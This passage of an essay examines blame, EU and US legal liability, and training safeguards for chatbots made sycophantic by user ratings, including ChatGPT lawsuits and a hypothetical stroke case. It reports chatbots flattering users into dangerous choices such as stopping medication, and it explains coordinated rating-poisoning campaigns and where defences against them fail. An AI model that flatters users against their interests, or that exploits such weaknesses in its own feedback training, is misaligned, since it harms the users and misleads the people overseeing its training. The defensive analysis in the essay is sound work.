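The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that pleasing answers can also weaken the judgement a vote is meant to express. The woman who found the praise for stopping medication heart-warming changed her mind only because the researchers showed her another answer. Unlike a user who sees only one reply, the developer can make that comparison before release.

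In a commentary on Tay, Northern Public Radio (2016) accused Microsoft of at first trying to "blame the victim". The phrase is too generous to the people who deliberately abused Tay, but it would fairly describe a developer that blamed its ordinary users for a flattering model.

### Whom people blame

Public opinion affects what companies admit to and whom people accuse, though it cannot settle who deserves blame. The most relevant experiments would involve systems that users teach. Scheutz points out that when a person teaches a machine a task and the machine misses something important, either the teaching or the learning algorithm may be at fault. In *Critic, compatriot, or chump?* (Groom, Chen and colleagues, 2010), people taught a robot their preferences. The robot then performed badly and blamed the person, itself or both as a team. Because the experiment varied whom the robot blamed,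 it was not designed to measure how people would divide blame among teacher, developer and machine.

Studies of ordinary chatbots suggest that few people mainly blame users. YouGov's *Consumers hold companies responsible for AI chatbot errors* surveyed more than 18,000 people in 17 markets about chatbots that give wrong information. Asked who was most to blame, 54 per cent chose the company using the chatbot, 26 per cent the chatbot's developer and 3 per cent the customers. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, 22 participants blamed the company when a chatbot pretended to have professional authority, 8 blamed the model and 2 the user. For exaggerated flattery, 6 named the user, some because they thought users should know better than to trust it. This second study's participants were all under 30 and many were students, so its counts are weak evidence about the wider public.

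People criticise users more readily when they can describe a case at length. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) often faulted a person for continuing to argue with a misbehaving AI, and those who knew more about AI often blamed poor prompts. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) studied role-play with chatbot characters that other users had created. When a conversation turned unpleasant, some people blamed the platform, others the character's creator, and others themselves.

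How much people blame a user depends heavily on what the user intended. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants scored each party's blame separately from 0 to 100.

| Story | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
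| The user asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| The user asks for money, a language model plans the hacking and a separate tool does it | 28 | 70 for the model, 79 for the tool |

The user who orders the crime resembles a campaign organiser, and participants judged that user harshly. But they also gave about 50 points to a user who had made an innocent request. If people judge raters the same way, they may blame the retired teacher far more than she deserves. The AI in these stories did not learn from its users, so this is only a guess.

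*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, on how people assign blame when AI systems make decisions about others. Simple explanations from the AI did not change how people assigned blame, but openly discriminatory ones increased the blame on both developers and users. Blame on developers was more closely related to how unfair the decision seemed, and blame on users to how much harm it did. This is a reason for caution after an incident like the man's stroke, because serious harm may lead people to blame users who could not have foreseen it.

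People also blame the AI itself. *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) used seven real incidents and varied whether the AI had done something immoral. When it had, participants judged the AI more harshly, but not the organisation, the programmer or the users. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo) asked 180 people to divide responsibility for such incidents among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, with no option to include users. People gave the AI about 4 percentage points more of the responsibility, and the company about 3 fewer, for each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much mind they saw in the AI.

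Describing a chatbot as if it were a person may not, by itself, do much to shift blame away from the company that made it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms, before and after reading about AI. Some read passages that described AI in human-like terms, and others read plainer versions. In the full sample of 815, which included a separate group that read about the dangers of AI, the human-like wording made little or no difference to the rankings. Reading such descriptions repeatedly over months might still have an effect.

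When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests to the story in which the user makes an innocent request, participants blamed the user significantly less, while their view of the AI hardly changed. They judged the developer about as harshly for skipping the tests as for ignoring bad results in another version. Parfit warned against treating blame as a fixed quantity to be divided. Nobody had told these participants to divide it, but they still blamed the user less as the story included more parties. If a company's statement mentions only its users and its chatbot, readers may therefore blame the users more than if it also said who approved the release.

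## What the law does with shared blame

A court can award compensation to the man who stopped his tablets without settling exactly how much blame everyone deserves. It mainly has to decide who must pay him, and who bears the loss if some of the people at fault are anonymous forum members. European and American law differ on this, so a developer might owe 900,000 for the same stroke in one place and 600,000 in another.

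### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) governs compensation for people injured by defective products, and it expressly counts software as a product. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that come onto the market after December 8, 2026, so it does not apply to Tay, Luda or the GPT-4o update. The 1985 directive it replaces still applies to older products. To see how the new directive would work, suppose that the man lives in the EU, that the developer first released its chatbot in 2027, and that the April update followed in 2028.

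Liability under the directive does not depend on fault. The man has to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused him damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7(2)(c), courts must consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release affects the product. The article does not specify which side this helps, so a developer might argue that people should expect a learning product to be less predictable. But according to the directive's preamble, which guides courts without binding them, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

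A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The developer might point out that its chatbot gave good advice in March. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates. A developer that can update its chatbot has that control. The defence is also unavailable if the defect results from the lack of an update needed for safety, so the developer could not use it if it discovered the problem in May and left the April version running.

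The developer might instead argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. It would have to prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover it, either at release or while the developer still controlled the product. What its own staff knew is irrelevant. This defence would probably fail, because Williams and colleagues described the danger of training on approval in 2024, and a few hundred questions about medication would have revealed the defect in this chatbot. EU countries may also keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and may introduce new exclusions for particular kinds of product.

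The forum's part in the harm does not reduce what the developer owes the man. Under Article 13(1), a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product also caused the damage. Even if retraining experiments showed that the forum's ratings were the main cause, the developer would have to pay in full and then try to recover money from the forum's members under national law. Under Article 13(2), a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. The developer could point out that the chatbot told the man in March to see his doctor, and that he did not. But it could not rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service, because a contract cannot limit liability under the directive.

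The man could also have a claim against the pharmacy chain. A company that presents itself as the maker of a product by putting its own name on it counts as a manufacturer. If the chain did this with the chatbot, he could claim the whole sum from either company, and the one that paid could seek a contribution from the other. If the chain just distributed the chatbot, it would be liable only if he could not identify a responsible company in the EU and the chain failed to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of his asking.

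The directive also makes the maker of a defective component liable, and a component can be intangible. It is unclear whether this covers data suppliers, because a batch of ratings may not count as a component of the model trained on it. Ordinary raters and forum members are not among the businesses that the directive makes liable.

### What the man must prove, and what he can claim for

Injured people rarely have access to a developer's training records. Under Article 9, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence if the man shows that his claim is plausible. The two answers he received in March and April would probably be enough. He could then ask for the test reports, the weights in the reward formula and the records of who approved the launch. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

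Article 10 also lets him rely on several presumptions, which the developer can try to rebut:

- If the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.
- If the chatbot was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other. A stroke is typical of what can happen to someone who stops taking blood pressure tablets.
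- If the technology makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the man only has to show that it is likely.

He also does not need to know whose ratings changed the model. If the April chatbot was unsafe, it was defective, whether the forum, ordinary users or the reward formula made it unsafe. His claim may therefore depend very little on the measurements that are so important for dividing blame.

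The developer's best argument might be that it gave the man information, and that wrong information does not make a product defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian paper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The man could reply that a chatbot is software, which is now a product by definition, and that he is complaining about how the developer trained it. His argument seems stronger, since the training affected answers to everyone and the developer could have tested for the fault, but judges have not yet ruled on it.

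The directive does not cover many of the harms that people associate with corrupted chatbots. Article 6 covers death, personal injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, damage to property that is not used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that are not used for work. Offensive output alone does not qualify, so someone who was disgusted by Grok's praise of Hitler could not claim, although someone who developed a recognised psychiatric illness might. Financial loss is also excluded unless it results from one of the listed kinds of damage, so the person who loses his savings on a bad business plan that a chatbot praised could not claim either. National law on negligence, defamation or discrimination may still help such people. The women whose messages Scatter Lab used for Luda relied on privacy law.

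### Is a retrained model a new product?

A developer may replace the model behind its chatbot every few weeks without changing the chatbot's name. The developer is liable for a defective update whether or not it counts as a "substantial modification", but that classification may affect deadlines and the legal position of deployers.

Where product safety rules set a threshold for a substantial modification, the directive uses that threshold. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new one or increase the risk. Routine retraining that barely affects the chatbot's answers would not be substantial. The April update probably would be, because the chatbot began to encourage people to do something dangerous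 that it had previously warned them against.

Oddly, under this definition, an update might count as a substantial modification if the developer never considered that training on ratings might produce dangerous flattery, but might not if the developer predicted this in its first risk assessment and went ahead anyway. A developer that predicted the danger would gain little, since it would still be liable for the defect and the assessment would be evidence that it had known the risk.

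A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period after which people can no longer sue. It can also make a deployer liable as a manufacturer. If the pharmacy chain retrained the model on its own customers' ratings, outside the developer's control, the chain would be liable as the maker of the new version, unless it proved that the defect was in a part it had not affected.

The hardest question is whether the new rules cover chatbots that people already use. Suppose a company released a chatbot in 2022 and retrains it substantially in 2027. Under the preamble, a product changed in this way becomes available on the date of the change, which suggests that the new rules should apply. But the article on scope makes this depend on when the product was "placed on the market", meaning when anyone first supplied it. The company could argue that it has supplied the same chatbot since 2022, while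 an injured user could argue that a new model is a new product. The user's argument seems stronger when the weights are new and the behaviour has changed noticeably, but courts will have to decide.

### The AI Act's rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act is a separate law that sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must design them to minimise "feedback loops", in which a system's biased outputs shape its later input, and must have measures to deal with any that remain.

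The April chatbot partly fits this description, because its developer trained it on ratings of the model's own answers. But if the bias began with users who already liked flattery, it did not come from the model's earlier outputs. A developer could also argue that a model whose weights stay fixed between releases does not "continue to learn", although that reading would exempt most systems that retrain on user feedback and make the rule nearly useless.

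Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The developer had authorised the forum members to rate answers, but hardly to organise false ratings, and the article expressly mentions manipulation of training data. A lawyer might still question whether the members were "unauthorised", because they used a button that the developer had given them.

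These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot is usually not one. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, education and credit decisions, and some in regulated products such as medical devices. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, contrast Article 15 with Article 55, which covers only the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 does not mention feedback loops.

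Even for high-risk systems, Article 15 does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed it until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. If a system is already on the market by then, the article will apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company that releases a recruitment chatbot in 2026 and retrains it on ratings every month might argue for years that the design has never changed significantly.

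Regulators can fine companies under the AI Act, but the fines do not compensate anyone. The Act could still help an injured person, because a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the person suffered. Someone injured by a high-risk system could rely on a breach of Article 15 once that article applies.

### Defects, negligence and intervening causes in the United States

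American injury law is mostly state law, and plaintiffs usually make several claims at once. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and of violating California's Unfair Competition Law.

Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists three grounds for it: manufacturing defects, design defects, and missing or ineffective warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle. The April chatbot's training worked as the developer had set it up, so the man would probably claim a design defect.

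California has two tests for this. The first is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, make this argument about ChatGPT. The second is whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, and the manufacturer has to prove that they do not. The man could point to the March version as a safer design that already existed.

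Strict liability generally applies to products, not services. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". If a court agrees, plaintiffs will have to rely on negligence and other claims. In a negligence case, the man would have to prove that the developer owed him a duty of care, that it was careless, and that this caused his injury. Most of the evidence about the developer's fault would then matter, including ignored warnings and the cost of testing.

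A developer in either kind of case may argue that someone else's act was the real cause. An act that comes between the defendant's conduct and the injury, called an intervening cause, ends the defendant's liability only if it was so unforeseeable or extraordinary that holding the defendant responsible would be unfair. Such an act normally doesn't excuse the defendant if the risk of it is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Dishonest feedback is the obvious risk of training on unfiltered ratings from the public, so the forum's campaign would probably not end the developer's liability. The developer would have a much better argument if an intruder had secretly rewritten the ratings in a well-protected database.

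### California's law against blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The developer of the April chatbot could not escape liability by arguing that the model had taught itself to flatter. The law rules out Matthias's responsibility gap as a legal defence, but does not settle whether he was right about moral blame.

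AB 316 stops the developer from blaming its model but does not make the developer automatically liable. It can still argue that the chatbot did not cause the stroke or that the developer could not have foreseen the danger. It can also present evidence that others were at fault, such as the forum, the pharmacy chain or the man himself.

### What plaintiffs allege about ChatGPT

The largest group of cases about a flattering chatbot is in California. In November 2025, lawyers for people who blamed ChatGPT for deaths and psychological injuries asked the state's courts to handle eight lawsuits together. Judge Stephen Murphy agreed in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3, and included twelve cases in what became proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported the request, while Adam Raine's father and one other plaintiff opposed it. Focal News'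 *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated cases at 33 on December 1. Microsoft is also a defendant, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

The lawyers who made the request alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to make people psychologically dependent on it. They listed its stored memory, human-like manner, constant availability and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* ties the cases to GPT-4o, but the sycophantic update that OpenAI released and withdrew in late April 2025 cannot explain all of them. Adam Raine died on April 11, about two weeks before its release. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that Zane Shamblin's parents blame the upgrade to GPT-4o for his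 mental illness and suicide. He died in July 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. The plaintiffs can argue that GPT-4o's design was defective throughout, so they do not have to connect these deaths to that update or to users' ratings.

One recent case resembles that of the man with the tablets. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Here too, no court has yet decided whether the allegation is true.

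States have also sued OpenAI. Florida was first, in June 2026, when its attorney general brought claims under the state's consumer protection law and common law. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that they followed an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety.

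The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They present its sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to keep them engaged and dependent. A state that sues over misleading claims usually has less need to prove that a particular answer caused a particular injury. Such a case may therefore be easier to win than a suit for one person's compensation, but the result would reveal less about who caused which harm. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded that it had built industry-leading protections for young people and would keep adding safeguards.

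### How OpenAI defends itself

OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argues the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

In a filing quoted by Futurism, the company also attributed any harm wholly or partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It added that he broke the terms of service by using ChatGPT while underage. Misuse can defeat a product claim if nobody could have foreseen it and it was the only cause of the injury. Otherwise, it may count toward the injured person's share of the fault and reduce the award. Calling the use unforeseeable seems weak, since a company with hundreds of millions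 of users could expect some teenagers to ignore an age rule and some distressed people to confide in its chatbot. The argument that the chatbot repeatedly recommended help is more serious, but its strength depends on what else the chatbot told him.

In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the alleged wrongdoer was a user who harmed other people. A woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

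Both defences concern the person who was using the chatbot. In the reported filings, OpenAI does not blame the people whose ratings helped train the chatbot. Blaming them would be risky, because OpenAI would have to explain why it trained on their ratings and how much weight it gave them.

### What the courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether GPT-4o was defective or whether it caused any of these deaths. The coordination order determined only that the cases involve common questions and that one court should manage them.

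A federal ruling on April 13, 2026 was also procedural. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate claims that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. OpenAI wanted the judge to dismiss or pause the case because a state court had a similar one about the mother's death. The judge refused because he doubted that the state case would settle every issue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). On the same day, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The emergency order was meant to protect his former girlfriend, who says the chatbot fuelled his delusions about her.

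A ruling about another company may be more useful to plaintiffs. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had died by suicide continue suing Character Technologies, which makes chatbot characters, for defective design and failure to warn. Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling went. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* says it is still undecided whether the chatbot was a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) interprets the ruling as treating the chatbot as a product where the claims concern its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The Chambers interpretation is closer to the judge's wording, but she was deciding only whether the case could continue, and the parties later settled.

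That distinction could help someone injured by a model trained for approval. The company may argue that the model's answer is speech and that the law should not punish the company for the opinions in it. But the company made a design decision when it chose to reward approval more than accuracy, before the model wrote the answer.

### Dividing an award of one million

Suppose a court values the man's losses at 1 million euros or dollars. Of this, 400,000 is for economic loss, such as medical bills and lost wages, and 600,000 is for pain and other non-economic harm. The court finds the developer 60 per cent at fault, the forum members 30 per cent and the man 10 per cent. Nobody can trace the forum members.

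| Rule | Economic loss | Other loss | The developer pays | The man loses because the forum members are untraceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive, if the court deducts the man's 10 per cent | 360,000 | 540,000 | 900,000 | 0 |
| California's general rule | 360,000 | 360,000 | 720,000 | 180,000 |
| Each party pays only its own share | 240,000 | 360,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 |

Under the EU rule, the developer pays the forum's share as well as its own. A court may reduce the man's compensation by 10 per cent but does not have to. He can recover the 600,000 only to the extent that his country's law compensates such losses.

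Under a rule called comparative fault, American states generally reduce an award by the injured person's share of the fault. California does this however large that share is, while many other states deny compensation to anyone who was mostly at fault. Since 1986, when several parties are at fault in California, each can have to pay all the economic loss, less the injured person's share, but only its own percentage of the non-economic loss. So the developer pays 90 per cent of 400,000 and 60 per cent of 600,000, a total of 720,000. In Arizona, each party generally pays only its own percentage of all the losses, so the man gets 600,000.

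In a California strict product liability claim, the injured person's own fault still reduces the award, as the state's Supreme Court held in 1978. But companies that supplied the same defective product cannot use one another's shares to reduce what they owe for non-economic loss. If the 30 per cent belonged to the pharmacy chain as a supplier of the chatbot, the developer could have to pay 900,000 and then seek a contribution from the chain. The forum members did not supply the product, so their share would probably still reduce the developer's payment to 720,000. It would not matter that they acted deliberately. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a jury found a bar 20 per cent at fault for an assault and the attacker 75 per cent, and a California appeal court made the bar pay only 20 per cent of the victim's non-economic damages.

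Under California's rule, the developer therefore has a financial reason to say that a coordinated campaign corrupted its model. If the ratings had come from blameless people like the retired teacher, there would be no 30 per cent to subtract. The man's share would still be 10 per cent, so the developer would be 90 per cent at fault and would owe 900,000. The developer would need evidence of a campaign, but the forum members would not be in court to dispute it, so the man's lawyers would have to examine that evidence themselves. In the EU, blaming the forum would save the developer money only if it could find the members and make them pay.

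## Designing safer training on user feedback

The developer of the April chatbot had several chances to stop the bad advice between the first user feedback and the release. No single safeguard would have dealt with both the forum and the thousands of people who sincerely liked warm answers. Limiting the feedback from each account hampers a campaign but doesn't stop sincere users from rewarding flattery, and a general test for sycophancy could miss a campaign about one kind of drug.

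### Collecting ratings

The developer can start with a notice beside the thumbs button, such as "This sends us the whole conversation, and we may use it to train the chatbot for everyone." The notice is easy to add, though the developer would lose ratings from people who then decide not to click. It keeps the developer from training on conversations that people thought were private. Saboteurs could also no longer plausibly claim not to know that their clicks affected other people. But a notice would not stop them, and the retired teacher would probably still click, because she would have no reason to think that a kind answer about her divorce is a bad training example.

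For each rating, the developer should also record the account, the time, the version of the model that wrote the answer, and the training runs that later used the rating. It needs these records to retrain without the forum's ratings, either to measure their effect or to remove it. Deleting the ratings from the database does not undo the changes they made to the model's weights. If the developer discovers the campaign in June, it has to go back to the March version and repeat all the later training, which is expensive.

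The records are a privacy risk too, since they link people to questions about their health and marriages. The developer can reduce that risk by replacing names with random codes and letting only a few employees match the codes to accounts. Even a matched code identifies only an account, which someone may have hijacked.

### Limiting what one account can do

Suppose a developer receives 100,000 ratings in a month, of which 20,000, or 20 per cent, come from 500 hostile accounts that gave 40 each. If the developer trains on at most two ratings from any account, only 1,000 hostile ratings remain. The limit also removes some honest ratings from people who rate often, leaving 70,000 of the original 80,000. The hostile share falls to 1.4 per cent.

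Even if they are a small share of the total, 1,000 ratings that all push in the same direction may be enough to change a model. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, about 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones changed a small model's multiple-choice answers, though a commercial model might need far more. The developer should still count the suspicious ratings on each subject as well as checking their share of the total.

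The limit makes a campaign harder to run. To get 20,000 ratings into training again, the organisers would need 10,000 accounts instead of 500. The forum's forty members gave five ratings each, so their total would fall from 200 to 80, below the 100 at which Hillel and colleagues found a statistically significant effect. But each member could make up the difference by opening two more accounts. The limit also discards useful ratings from people who rate often and well, such as a nurse who corrects the chatbot every day. The developer could invite people like her to join a separate panel of reviewers whose identities it has checked.

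The developer could also discard ratings of answers that the user dictated, since approval of a dictated sentence is poor evidence of what the model should write for anyone else. Hillel and colleagues, for example, dictated a true statement and a false one and had the model flip a coin to choose between them. A filter that compared prompts with answers would probably catch the simplest cases. But it would also remove honest ratings of text that users had asked the model to edit lightly, and attackers could try to evade it by describing the falsehood indirectly.

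Waiting a few weeks before training on a rating gives the developer time to find hijacked accounts and public calls for sabotage, but the delay doesn't suit every product. Jackson and colleagues want the feedback used to train Cursor's programming model to come from the version they are training, or nearly so. They warn that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Waiting would be much less of a problem for a chatbot that gets a new version every month or two.

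Checks for coordinated ratings also belong at this stage. These checks are unreliable evidence of guilt, but the developer doesn't have to prove guilt to leave a rating out of one training run. It can set the suspicious ratings aside, ask someone to read a sample, and put them back if they turn out to come from, for example, a patients' association with a genuine complaint.

### Deciding which raters to trust

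A developer can also give more weight to raters who have proved reliable. In 2022, Ju and colleagues at Meta tested early versions of this idea in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users, half of whom were trolls. They first trained models on part of the data and used them to predict the labels in the rest. They treated labels that disagreed with the predictions as suspicious, along with users who had many such labels.

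| Method | Errors with no trolls | Errors with trolls who usually reverse labels | Errors with trolls who call subtle abuse safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use every label | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove the trolls' data perfectly | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Looking at both labels and users worked best against ordinary trolls, and did little harm when there were none. But only 54 per cent of the examples it removed in the ordinary troll test were the trolls' bad ones. In a smaller test on 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations, a method that considered a user's other messages also identified bad messages better than one that judged each message alone.

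The results in the last column are the most worrying. The trolls there submitted only abusive messages that were hard to recognise as abuse, and labelled them all safe. None of the methods that Ju and colleagues tried did better than using every label, and most did worse. They suspect this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same kind. The forum could have a similar problem. If few honest people rate answers about blood pressure tablets, a method that looks for disagreement with honest raters will find very little.

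Newer methods have related weaknesses. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability from disagreements among people who judged the same pair of answers. This suits paid annotators better than chatbot users, who seldom rate the same answer as anyone else. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) allows negative weights, so a consistent liar's dislike counts in an answer's favour. But it is hard to tell who is lying from the ratings alone, because they might look much the same if the honest and dishonest groups swapped places.

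*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own weight between 0 and 1, where ½ means the label carries no information. The method depends on most comparisons being reliable, which is reasonable to assume for the 71,000 ratings that remain in the example but doubtful for the few hundred that might concern medication.

An obvious saboteur is easier to handle. *BayesJudge* (2026) describes a simulation in which one rater always chose the same answer, whatever the question. The method detected the pattern and kept it from distorting the other estimates. A forum member who rates recipes honestly and lies only about tablets would be much harder to isolate.

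*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes checking whether people give the same judgement at another time or when the question is framed differently, and giving less weight to those who don't. This should reduce the influence of careless clicks. During a coordinated sabotage campaign, however, it could give saboteurs more weight than honest users, because a determined saboteur can repeat the same judgement every time, while an honest user may reconsider.

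Trust weights also conflict with a strict limit on ratings per account, since two ratings are little evidence of whether an account is trustworthy. The developer can avoid this by using all of an account's ratings to set its trust weight but training on only two of them.

### Limiting how much approval counts

Limiting how much weight training gives to users' approval works against both campaigns and sincere flattery. Han and colleagues at Meta found that they could effectively keep a model from being optimized too strongly for heart reactions by trying several weights and comparing the results. They thought their moderate version had a healthy balance, although it still used "bye" nearly three times as often as the original. The limit has to apply to the combined weight of thumbs, hearts and return visits, because several small weights can add up to a large one. It also rules out some changes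 that users would have liked for good reasons.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness, a stricter rule that they did not test. The flattering reply about the tablets, for example, scored only 5 out of 10 for accuracy. If approval counts only for replies that score at least 7, the flattering reply loses to the cautious one however much users like it. The rule fails if the accuracy score is wrong. Praise for "listening to your body" contains no plain factual error, so a poor scoring model might give it an 8.

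### Combining ratings from people who may lie

Developers can also change how they combine different people's preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a training method strategyproof if nobody can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. They show that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single dishonest rater can almost completely spoil the result.

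One of their examples, put in terms of a chatbot, has two raters, one who cares only about warmth and one who cares only about accuracy. Reply A offers half a point of each. Reply B offers three quarters of a point of warmth and no accuracy. If both raters are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so training favours A. But the first rater can pretend to dislike accuracy as much as she likes warmth, though she doesn't care about it either way. Her reported value for A then falls to zero and A's total falls to 0.5, so training favours B, the reply she prefers.

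Fully preventing raters from manipulating training would sacrifice too much model quality. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with *k* raters, any method that gives raters no incentive to misreport their preferences can do *k* times worse than the best possible model. The proof uses a classic result about voting, that a rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

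Their compromise is to estimate what each rater values and take the median, with some caution about errors in the estimates. Suppose four people value accuracy at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and a fifth, who really values it at 0, reports −10. The average is about −1.3, but the median is 0.8, the same as if he had told the truth. Under the researchers' assumptions, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each rater makes. Someone who rates responses only twice a year provides almost no data for estimating their values. One person with many accounts can also move the median, and the median can fail to reflect the values of an honest minority with an unusual medical condition.

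Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tried a simpler method in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Before training, it ranks all pairs of answers by how much damage a reversed label could do, which depends on how much the two answers differ. It then removes the highest-ranked pairs without trying to work out whose labels are false.

One study trained a model on 160,000 pairs with 30 per cent of the labels reversed, which it describes as a severe stress test. It measured how far the model's choices departed from those of a model trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attacker had reversed the most damaging pairs, removing those pairs cut the difference from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attack steered the model towards a chosen target, the best version of the defence left a difference of 0.118. That was 9.3 per cent lower than the 0.130 left by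 a simpler defence that only discouraged the model from changing much.

In some tests with fewer reversed labels, the method could also do more harm than it prevented. The developer has to guess the maximum number of false labels in advance. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the developer throws away more good data. Yang and colleagues mainly tested simple models built on fixed representations of text, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a full chatbot.

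### Measuring benefit later

None of these methods helps if honest people prefer answers that are bad for them. To detect that, the developer needs to know how things turned out for those people. The easiest long-term measure is whether people keep using the product. Han and colleagues found that users who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But people also came back more often to the sycophantic GPT-4o, so returning is poor evidence that the product is good for them.

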